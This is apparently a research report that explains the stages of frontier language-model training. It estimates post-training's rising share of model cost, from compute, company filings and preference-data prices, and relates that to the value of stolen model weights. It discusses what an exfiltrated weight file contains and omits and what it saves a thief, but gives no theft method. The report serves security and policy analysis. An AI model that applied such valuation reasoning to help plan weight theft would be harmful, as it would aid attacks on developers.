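# The rising share of post-training and reinforcement learning in the cost of frontier AI models, and what it does to the value of stolen weights

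## How a frontier model is trained and what a copy of its weights contains

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models. How well a model performs depends on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that the program uses to compute each fragment. Developers spend heavily on data, research and chips to produce good weights, but the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run and modify the model. RAND, an American policy research institute, therefore focused on the weights when it studied how AI companies should defend themselves, and called them a company's "crown jewels".

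Developers train a model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to make the base model useful. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk at Cornell University, traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI, which first used it prominently when it released GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's InstructGPT had already set a three-step pattern for post-training in 2022. Lambert said the recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three years before it.

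### Following one model through training

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them, so the stages are easier to follow in an open model. One such model is Olmo 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports how long each stage took. The version in the table has 32 billion weights and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is small compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model from 2026 that has 1.6 trillion.

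| Stage | What went in | Time and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code | 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Mid-training | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, richer in maths, code and question-answering | 1.5 days, 512 chips per run |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | About 1 day on 1,024 chips |
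| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million worked examples | About 2 days, with four trial runs on 256 chips each |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | 18 hours for a set of trial runs on 64 chips each, spread over several days |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 tasks with automatic scoring | About 5 days, and later 21 more days on 224 chips |

Excluding those last 21 days, the sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, not counting the cost of the research behind the training recipe.

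**Pretraining.** A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a trillion tokens make up 3 to 5 terabytes of text, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*. The weights start as random numbers. For each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training code then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, some reasoning and a good deal of programming. Pretraining does not produce an assistant, because its objective favours statistically likely text over text that is true or does what a user asked (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*).

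The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. When the model predicts a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, so training needs about 6 FLOP per weight per token. Pretraining Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, therefore took about 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Chips never reach their peak speed, and Ettinger and colleagues got about 41% of it. Dividing the FLOP count by the peak speed times this fraction, called the utilisation, gives the chip-hours that a developer pays for.

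**Mid-training** keeps the same next-token objective, but the developer chooses data for the skills the finished model will need and lengthens the passages so that the model can handle long documents. In Olmo 3, this stage raised the average on a group of maths tests from 48.4 to 69.7, and on a group of coding tests from 29.8 to 39.7. The long-context extension then lowered the maths average to 61.4. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes much more extensive mid-training for recent coding models, with stages of hundreds of billions of tokens, much of it records of software agents at work.

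Developers disagree about how to classify this stage. Ettinger and colleagues count it as part of making the base model, whereas Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it among post-training techniques. The choice can shift a lot of compute between the two categories.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on requests paired with good answers, still by predicting the next token. The model learns to treat its input as something to answer, and learns what form the answer should take. People wrote the example answers for InstructGPT. For Olmo 3, other language models wrote most of them, including long passages of reasoning, and the team filtered out answers that were unfinished or failed a check.

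**Preference training** uses comparisons between answers. In the original method, described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), people rank several answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A cheaper method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preference training usually changes a model's tone, its helpfulness and what it refuses to do.

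Olmo 3's developers instead used this stage to keep improving their model after further imitation of a stronger model's answers had started to make it worse. They paired each of the stronger model's answers with one from a much weaker model and trained on the contrast, which improved their model. No human judged the pairs. Some developers skip this stage altogether, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes as common for models meant for reasoning and agent work.

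**Reinforcement learning** (RL) trains the model on scores instead of example answers. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the complete attempt (called a rollout), and the training code changes the weights to favour what scored well. Most of Olmo 3's graders were simple programs. For maths, a program compared the final answer with the known one and returned 1 or 0. For programming, it ran a set of tests. Only general chat used another language model as the grader.

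In each reinforcement learning (RL) update, the model tries the same task several times, and each attempt counts for its score minus the group's average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successes. If all eight fail, every attempt counts zero and the code discards the task. RL therefore cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes, a limit that *What Broke & Why* stresses, and it depends on the earlier training stages to make success at least occasional. It also needs a great many attempts, called rollouts. In Olmo 3's run, 20 machines generated rollouts while 8 updated the weights.

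On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, Olmo 3 scored 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7% after preference training and 72.5% after RL. The extra 21 days of RL raised its score to 78.1%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 85.3% to 86.4% over the same stages. The later training therefore made the model better at solving problems but added little to its knowledge.

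Agents need more elaborate practice than maths problems with an answer key. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes an open family of models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The team trained the largest model in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces, programs or websites with tasks and a grader. These included a code sandbox, a search engine and simulated users. The team trained five separate experts from the same starting weights (for search, knowledge work, tool use, science and instruction-following) and then merged them into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) also describes training separate specialists, which the team combined by distillation, where a single model learned from the outputs of all of them.

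### The same request before and after post-training

Lambert gave two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to other subjects, including the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by post-training that base model, replied in two sentences with the president's name and the dates of his two terms.

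Both models had learned the fact, but the base model treated the request as the opening of a web page and continued the page. Post-training changes how a model responds to a request, and the competition scores above show that it also increases the number of problems a model can solve. The difference between base and post-trained models is shrinking because developers now put instructions, worked reasoning and agent records into mid-training. A base model of 2026 may already behave much like an assistant.

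### What the file contains

During training, the developer regularly saves the weights to disk, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The K2 Team published 68 checkpoints for its largest model. A base model is one checkpoint, and the finished model is a later one. Post-training changes the values of the weights but normally not their number, so the base and finished models take up about the same amount of disk space.

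The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights at two bytes each, or 758 gigabytes, which is exactly the size of the published file. An attacker who can move that much data out of a company's network unnoticed can take either the base model or the finished one. The two are usually the same size, but DeepSeek trained most of V4's weights to work at four bits each during post-training, so the finished model can take up less space than its base.

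The size of the file also doesn't show what the model cost. K2-Horizon's largest model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a fraction of the weights, about 24 billion of the 379 billion. Its pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the same rule as before. That is twice the figure for Olmo 3, while the file is about twelve times as large. Post-training could double the cost of a model without making its file any larger.

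### What the file leaves out

The K2 Team set out to publish everything, so its release shows what a thief with only the weights would lack. Besides the finished models, it includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories, the logs of 58 training runs and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints.

The training data is the largest thing missing from a copy of the weights. A model may have memorised some passages, but nobody can recover the full corpus from the weights. The copy also lacks the RL environments and graders, including the sandboxes, simulated users, test suites and answer keys. It doesn't include the code that runs training across thousands of chips, or the separate expert models that a developer trained and then merged.

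Staff knowledge is harder to list, but it includes which training settings worked and which didn't. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, because theory, particularly for RL, can't yet predict which will work. The weights come from the chosen run and contain no record of the others. When it announced Olmo 3, the Allen Institute said that sharing only the final result "misses the crucial context needed for modifications and improvements" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

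A thief can use a stolen model without its RL environments, because the weights already contain the skills the model learned in them. The missing environments matter if the thief wants to build a successor. Fine-tuning the stolen model on new examples is straightforward, but repeating or extending its RL requires tasks and graders that someone has to build again.

### What a stolen copy is worth

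Replacement cost is the least that someone without the weights would have to spend to get an equally good model. It is a better measure of a thief's gain than the developer's spending. For example, anyone can download Olmo 3 for free, so stealing it would save a thief nothing, however much the Allen Institute spent on it.

Professional valuers use the same idea. The *International Valuation Standards* (2024) distinguish the cost of an exact replica from the cost of making a similar asset of equivalent utility with current methods, and generally treat the second as determining what a buyer would pay. Under title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021), a court can fine an organisation convicted of stealing a trade secret up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater. That value includes the research and reproduction costs that the organisation avoided through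 the theft.

Replacement cost can fall well below what the developer originally spent, because chips get cheaper, methods appear in the literature and rivals publish models that are nearly as good. It can also exceed the cost of the final training run, because an outsider has to pay for failed experiments as well.

Lambert's talk included an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. That estimate covers the two companies as a whole, not any one model. Post-training's share of a single model's cost depends on what one counts and in which unit.

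The post-training premium is the extra money a thief saves by stealing the finished weights instead of the base model. It equals the cost of the cheapest way to post-train the base model to the same standard, which may be less than the developer spent. A more expensive post-training stage therefore doesn't necessarily make the finished weights more valuable to steal.

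## Deciding which costs to count

The post-training share is post-training cost divided by the model's total cost. Two people who agree on every dollar a developer spent can still report very different shares if they count different costs.

### The choices

Before the final training run, which produces the released weights, a developer trains small models to test ideas, restarts failed jobs and sometimes trains whole models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and in roughly the following year 22.6% and 12.3% at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Counting the other work therefore makes the total several times larger. It changes the post-training share only if that work is split differently between pre-training and post-training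 than the final runs are, and outsiders rarely know the split.

Even the term "final run" is imprecise in post-training. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning involved four parallel trial runs, and counting only one would cut the cost of that stage to a quarter.

Mid-training can be counted as either pretraining or post-training, because developers disagree about where it belongs. Olmo 3's mid-training and long-context extension together took about 2,560 chip-days. That is only 6% of what its pretraining took, but more than its supervised fine-tuning took. The choice therefore hardly changes the pretraining figure but changes the post-training figure a lot.

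Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. Denain and Wu count the compute for generating it as research, not as part of the final run. That is reasonable when the data is used to train many models, but in post-training the rule treats similar work differently. Suppose a developer has a model attempt a million problems, then fine-tunes on the correct solutions. This closely resembles RL, but the attempts count as research, whereas attempts made during RL count as part of the final run.

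A developer can use one RL environment to train several models, which makes it hard to decide how much of its price to count toward each. Charging the whole price to the first model makes the later ones look cheap. Spreading the price requires guessing how many models will use the environment before it stops being useful, which happens once a model succeeds at nearly every attempt and the scores no longer separate good attempts from bad. An outsider who wants only one model has to pay the full price for the environment.

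Staff costs are large enough to matter and hard to assign. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, against $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. About $1.1 billion of the personnel figure was stock-based pay, and the total fell from the previous quarter because some option awards had fully vested, so it is a poor measure of how much work people did. Staff costs are larger relative to compute at smaller companies. The research group Epoch AI puts MiniMax's staff costs in the first nine months of 2025 at about a third of its research compute costs, and Z.ai's in the first half of that year at about two fifths.

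The last choice is the unit. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars with a formula that also shows how the units come apart:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If utilisation halves, the same FLOP cost twice as much. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, in which the chips spend much of their time generating rollouts, they assume 5–20% in the main text of their article and 1–10% in the appendix. This discrepancy could easily double the estimated dollar cost of an RL run.

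Counting chip-hours accounts for differences in utilisation but not in price. Short-term commitments made up $5.0 billion, about half, of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill. In its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company says that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If a developer pretrains on capacity it reserved years ahead and rents extra chips at short notice for RL, the post-training share will be higher in dollars than in chip-hours. A dollar count can also include environments, human-written data and salaries, which can't be measured in FLOP.

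### One invented model, three shares

Suppose a developer spends $240 million on a model. It pays $2 per chip-hour, and its chips peak at 10^15 FLOP per second. They reach 40% of that speed in pretraining and mid-training, and 10% in post-training, which is nearly all RL. The developer will reuse the RL environments for three later models.

The table gives the spending and three ways to sort it. The FLOP count covers only the arithmetic in the final runs. The other two counts are in dollars. The model count covers what went into this model, and the project count covers everything the developer paid for.

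| Item | Spending | FLOP count | Model count | Project count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | $60m | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Mid-training run | $12m | Pretraining | Pretraining | Post-training |
| Post-training runs | $24m | Post-training | Post-training | Post-training |
| Synthetic examples for fine-tuning | $6m | Left out | Post-training | Post-training |
| RL environments | $20m | Left out | Post-training, a quarter of the price | Post-training, the full price |
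| Pretraining experiments | $40m | Left out | Left out | Pretraining |
| Post-training experiments | $30m | Left out | Left out | Post-training |
| Pretraining staff | $20m | Left out | Left out | Pretraining |
| Post-training staff | $28m | Left out | Left out | Post-training |
| **Post-training share** | | **8%** | **33%** | **50%** |

In the FLOP count, $60 million buys 30 million chip-hours of pretraining, which at 40% utilisation is about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Mid-training adds 0.86 × 10^25. The post-training runs take 12 million chip-hours but perform only 0.43 × 10^25 FLOP, or 8% of the total. In the model count, post-training costs $35 million out of $107 million, or about 33%, made up of $24 million for the runs, $6 million for the examples and $5 million for a quarter of the environments. In the project count, post-training costs $120 million out of $240 million, or 50%.

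These counts suit different purposes. A regulator checking whether a model crosses a compute threshold needs FLOP. The model count is closest to what people usually mean by the cost of a model. A company planning to start from nothing must also budget for experiments and staff, so it needs something like the project count.

Changing one choice at a time shows which ones matter for this model. Measuring the same final runs in chip-hours instead of FLOP raises the share from 8% to 25%. Keeping FLOP but moving mid-training into post-training raises it from 8% to 23%. Charging the environments in full raises the model count from 33% to 41%. Adding the experiments brings in another $70 million but raises it only from 33% to 37%, because the developer divided its experiments between the phases in much the same way as its other spending.

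These effects depend on the invented figures. If the mid-training run were bigger, the choice about mid-training would matter most. A developer that bought very few environments could ignore whether they are reused.

### What company accounts can settle

Company accounts seem to avoid this problem because they record real spending. The most detailed accounts from a leading American developer are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company spent more on them in the third quarter than in the whole first half.

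That figure covers both developing models and deploying them, which means answering customers' requests. The prospectus says the company needs compute to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic's measure of "compute efficiency" divides revenue by the cost of all this infrastructure (explained in Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). When customers use Claude more, this cost rises even if the company trains nothing new.

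An outsider who knew how many tokens Anthropic processed for customers, and the cost of each, could estimate the serving bill and subtract it from the total. The filing gives neither figure, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, and it doesn't report how much of the contracted capacity is in use. A rougher estimate can use the margin given in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that margin means revenue less the cost of serving customers, and if it applies to the whole first half, serving took about $2.4 billion and left $6.5 billion for everything else. Both conditions are uncertain. The remainder would still mix pretraining, post-training, experiments and perhaps free users, so finding the post-training share would require a breakdown by stage. Purchased data would need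 a separate entry, because fees to the people who write examples or build environments are not compute. An analyst should look for the breakdown and the data entry in the notes to the accounts before deriving any share from the total.

The timing of recorded costs also makes training runs harder to compare. Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a cloud service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now also leases equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic accounts for these leases more like investments, spreading out the cost. Two identical training runs could therefore be recorded differently depending on who supplied the chips.

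Spending is also growing so fast that the choice of quarter matters. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You 2026), an Epoch AI estimate from November, puts the company's bill at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for one quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. At fourfold annual growth, a company spends about 41% more each quarter than in the one before, so matching a model to the wrong quarter produces an error of about that size. Denain and Wu match spending to the models released one quarter later, which is sensible but can't be exact.

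The prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, are more detailed, enough to separate research compute from the cost of serving customers. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on serving in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on serving in the first half of that year. The same breakdown puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving, but those figures come from press reports that predate the company's filing.

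Figures for research compute do not isolate post-training. The two Chinese companies' accounts do not show what they spent on final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the FLOP of each published model, and their estimates combine pretraining and post-training. MiniMax's spending also covers Hailuo, a family of video generators, and the estimate for one Hailuo model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's figure includes fees to outside suppliers of compute but not the cost of hardware it owns. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu give $141 million for four quarters, while Epoch AI gives $142 million for three of them, so at least one of the periods or amounts is probably wrong.

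SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, rents chips to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement at $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters. That helps establish the price of compute, but a supplier's contract doesn't show whether the customer used the chips for pretraining, RL or chatbot traffic.

Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This figure, too, covers the whole company.

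A developer's accounts are most useful for setting an upper limit on what it could have spent on a model. Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026, for example, is too low for it to have spent $10 billion on compute to post-train one model in that period. Accounts can also show how staff costs compare with compute costs. To divide spending between training stages, an analyst has to use technical papers and developers' own statements about particular models.

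### The convention from here on

From here on, the post-training share covers the final model's own training stages, including the training of any specialist models that the developer merged or distilled into it, because their skills end up in its weights. Mid-training appears as a separate item so readers can count it as either pre-training or post-training. The share excludes experiments and staff unless otherwise noted.

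This report states the unit for every share of cost. Shares in FLOP or chip-hours count the training runs, including RL rollouts. Shares in dollars also count the data and environments for those runs, with the price of a reused environment spread over the models that use it. Counted this way, the invented model's cost is 56% pretraining, 11% mid-training and 33% post-training in dollars, compared with 77%, 15% and 8% in FLOP.

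## Pricing human preference data

Preference data records which of two or more answers a person or model preferred. Developers buy it for qualities that a program can't check, such as whether a story is engaging or an explanation is clear. They ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes in his textbook, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### How a comparison trains a model

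The best-documented purchase of preference data is the one behind Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose the better one and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The answers came from two different versions of the model, which made them less alike. Meta collected helpfulness and safety judgements under separate guidelines and trained a separate reward model on each.

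Each reward model gives an answer a single score, r. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to comparisons and that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls the backbone of reward modelling:

probability that the chosen answer wins = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives the chosen one a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss, so it changes the scores most where the model ranks a pair wrongly. Meta also subtracted a margin from the score difference, using a larger margin when the annotator had marked a clear win.

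The finished helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63% of the helpfulness comparisons that Meta had held back for testing. It agreed on 81% of the pairs with a significantly better answer but only 55% of the near-ties, close to the 50% expected by chance. Meta had paid for all of its comparisons, but when it trained Llama 3 a year later it discarded the pairs in the two weakest categories, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

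With a reward model, a developer can score any number of new answers without asking people to rate them. Meta had Llama 2 write several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the model on it. In the last round, Meta added RL, using the same scores as the reward.

Direct preference optimisation applies the same loss to the language model itself. It replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more probable the answer has become since this stage of training began. Meta chose this method for Llama 3 because it needed less compute than RL and worked better, though Meta still trained a reward model to select examples for fine-tuning. The method needs the same comparisons, so it doesn't reduce the cost of data.

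Comparisons also go out of date as the chat model improves, because it writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model becomes less accurate. Meta therefore collected Llama 2's comparisons in weekly batches, always on answers from recent versions, and went through six rounds of collection and training for Llama 3.

### What Llama 2's comparisons cost

The price of a set of comparisons is:

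cost = comparisons × minutes each ÷ 60 × hourly rate × overhead

Overhead is a multiplier that covers annotator training, quality checks and the vendor's margin. Touvron and colleagues report 1,418,091 comparisons but not the time or price of each, so both figures have to come from other projects.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that annotators spend between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) measured 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes, for deliberately hard questions with long answers. Llama 2's answers were shorter, averaging 234 tokens, but its annotators also had to write the prompts. Two and seven minutes per pair are reasonable lower and upper limits.

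*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) paid crowd workers $18 an hour, while *MINT* (2023) used the average American private-sector wage of $33.82 an hour. Overhead is harder to estimate. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a preference dataset from Nvidia, annotators took a course and a test of 35 sample answers, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. None of these papers reports a vendor's margin, so the overhead multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5 below are guesses.

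| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per comparison | 2 | 7 |
| Hourly rate | $18 | $33.82 |
| Overhead | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Price per comparison | $0.90 | $9.86 |
| All 1,418,091 comparisons | $1.3m | $14.0m |

Pretraining took 1,720,320 chip-hours for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, and 3,311,616 for all four sizes combined. The combined figure is the better comparison because Meta used the preference data across the family. At an assumed $2 per hour for each Nvidia A100 chip, pretraining all four models cost $6.6 million. The preference data therefore cost between 0.2 and about 2 times as much as pretraining. With chip prices from $1 to $3 per hour, the range widens to between 0.13 and 4.2 times.

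The other human data, written examples for supervised fine-tuning, was smaller. Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 examples, which would have cost $1.4 million even at $50 each. It had found that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', and moved annotation effort to comparisons.

When the model came out, Lambert independently estimated in his newsletter that the preference data cost $20–25 million at market rates (Interconnects' *Llama 2*). Within days he corrected this to about $8 million because he had confused prompts with turns of conversation (Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*). The corrected figure works out to $5.64 per comparison and is about 1.2 times the pretraining bill at $2 per chip-hour. The old figure still circulates, for example in Latent Space's *Llama 2*, which gives about $20 million.

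Lambert also states in his first post that Meta took three votes on each pair, which would triple both figures in the table. One vote per comparison seems more likely, since the annotator writes the prompts as the conversation goes along.

The formula also leaves out comparisons that the buyer pays for and throws away. Lambert's textbook describes a typical small contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers discard much of the early data while they and the vendor settle the instructions, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model.

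Llama 2 is now mainly of historical interest. Pretraining its largest version took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Olmo 3 took. The same comparisons would add only 2–23% to the $60 million pretraining cost of the hypothetical model in the previous section.

### Estimates that human data costs more than compute

The most cited claim of this kind comes from Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, which estimates that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the compute cost of training leading models. Zhu and Kang calculated labelling spending by adding up the estimated revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox. They calculated compute cost by adding up the reported costs of the final training runs of leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama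 3.1 405B.

The two sides of the ratio cover different things. A vendor's annual revenue includes everything its customers bought, including data for experiments, testing and unreleased models, while the compute side covers only one final run per model. Zhu and Kang state that they count only this marginal compute, but the ratio depends heavily on that choice. If final runs took about a tenth of every developer's research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, labelling would come to about 30% of research compute, not 310%. The revenues also leave out smaller vendors and annotators whom developers employ directly, so the true figure could be higher. The ratio describes an industry in one year and can't give the post-training share of any one model's cost.

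Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, largely because of Mercor. Total costs can't have grown that much, because vendors with combined revenue of $1 billion in 2024 would have taken in only $11 million the year before, roughly what Meta may have spent on Llama 2 alone. The figure may be an average of the companies' growth rates, which one very young company could inflate.

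Zhu and Kang's two case studies avoid the problem with revenue because each looks at one model, but both assume a price of $100 per example. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 training examples, which at that price would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model for writing database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 examples, so its data would cost 167 times as much as its compute. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute at a tenth of the assumed price. But the compute figures cover only the RL runs and exclude pretraining the base models. The $100 price also assumes that a person labelled each example, and MiniMax doesn't report what it paid. The examples are also RL tasks, which cost far more to write than preference comparisons do to make.

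Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025) gives Lambert's later estimates of post-training costs: well under $1 million for the first LLaMA model, $10–20 million for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1. Unlike his earlier estimates, these are guesses at the full cost, mostly staff and data, and the last one includes a post-training team of about 200 people. Llama 3's developers don't say how many comparisons they used in total. If the number was similar to Llama 2's, as Lambert assumes, his price of $5–20 each implies $7–28 million for the comparisons. Most of the rest would be staff, which this report excludes from the post-training share. In the same article, Lambert calls post-training "still far cheaper than pretraining", so his figures don't support the claim that human data cost more than compute for Llama 3.1.

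Two other works that often come up in this debate don't measure spending. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* estimates what it would cost developers to pay people for writing the training text, which they rarely do. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, forecasts more than $100 billion a year in data spending by 2030, much of it on expert-written tasks.

Llama 2's human comparisons plausibly cost about as much as its pretraining. The evidence for later models is much weaker, and since 2023 developers have found a cheaper source of judgements.

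### Models as judges

A developer can ask a language model which of two answers is better and train on its judgement. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the price of a judgement at $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person. The human figure was based on a per-word rate for classification work and left out the cost of training annotators. By 2026 the gap had grown. Lambert's textbook puts a human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a model's at less than a cent. At a cent each, model judgements for as many pairs as Meta bought for Llama 2 would cost $14,000, about 1% of the low estimate above. An outsider rebuilding this stage today could pay that price for most comparisons, so the developer's original spending on annotators is a poor guide to replacement cost.

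Written principles let a developer control what the model rewards. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model replaces people in comparing answers. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the method as particularly effective for making models harmless. People still write the principles, but only once, and each further judgement requires only compute.

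Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one, do the same for individual tasks. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 mark code samples as pass or fail on correctness and style, and kept only samples that passed both. At first this made the model worse because the filter mostly removed the hardest problems, so the team had to revise some of those answers until they passed. According to Lambert, current RL relies heavily on language models as graders wherever a program can't check the answer.

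Some comparisons need no judge. In maths, a developer can pair a correct solution with a wrong one. For instructions such as "respond in all lowercase", the developer can generate one answer with the instruction and one without it, then use a program to confirm which complies.

Cheap judgements from AI models can be inaccurate. In *HRLAIF* (2024), simple prompting of GPT-3.5 gave the right preference on only 56% of maths problems. A multi-step procedure raised this to 80% and added about a tenth to the cost. *TaP* (2025) found that models agreed with each other on more than 90% of comparisons, while three doctoral students agreed on nearly 80%. But models that agree can still be wrong, since they may share the same biases. GPT-4, for example, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it.

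Skywork-Reward-V2 shows how a developer can combine the two sources. Its team had people verify fewer than 500,000 pairs and used them to guide the automatic selection of tens of millions more. Adding 12 million unselected pairs hardly improved the reward model. Human verification was cheap, at $0.10–0.70 per pair, but slow. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000–3,000 judgements a week for about nine months.

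### What people still compare

Developers now pay people mainly for comparisons that need taste, expertise or fluency in a particular language. The clearest public example is Nvidia's dataset of 40,476 comparisons, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025). About 46% cover general requests, 22% code, 20% languages other than English and 12% science, technology and mathematics. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions and software engineering experience for code. Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, despite having access to the strongest models.

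Three to five people judged each pair independently, and each wrote a short justification. At the high price for Llama 2, about $10 per judgement, each comparison would cost $30–50 and the whole set $1.2–2.0 million. Specialists probably charge more per judgement. Each human comparison has become more expensive, but developers need far fewer of them.

Some projects collect more training data from each reading. In the study that measured seven minutes per comparison, annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, which took only 9% longer. The team could use these marked passages to construct about ten training pairs per comparison instead of one.

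Developers also collect comparisons from users, at little or no cost per judgement. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows users two answers to choose between. Arena runs a public site where visitors vote between models. According to Lambert's lecture, it reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of starting to sell such testing to businesses. Much of that money pays for evaluating models, which is not a training cost.

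Lambert advises newcomers to start with judgements from models and expects larger operations to add human judgements later. He writes that, apart from comparisons, developers now use human data mainly for new prompts and for tasks that challenge the best models.

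## Pricing expert work and reinforcement learning environments

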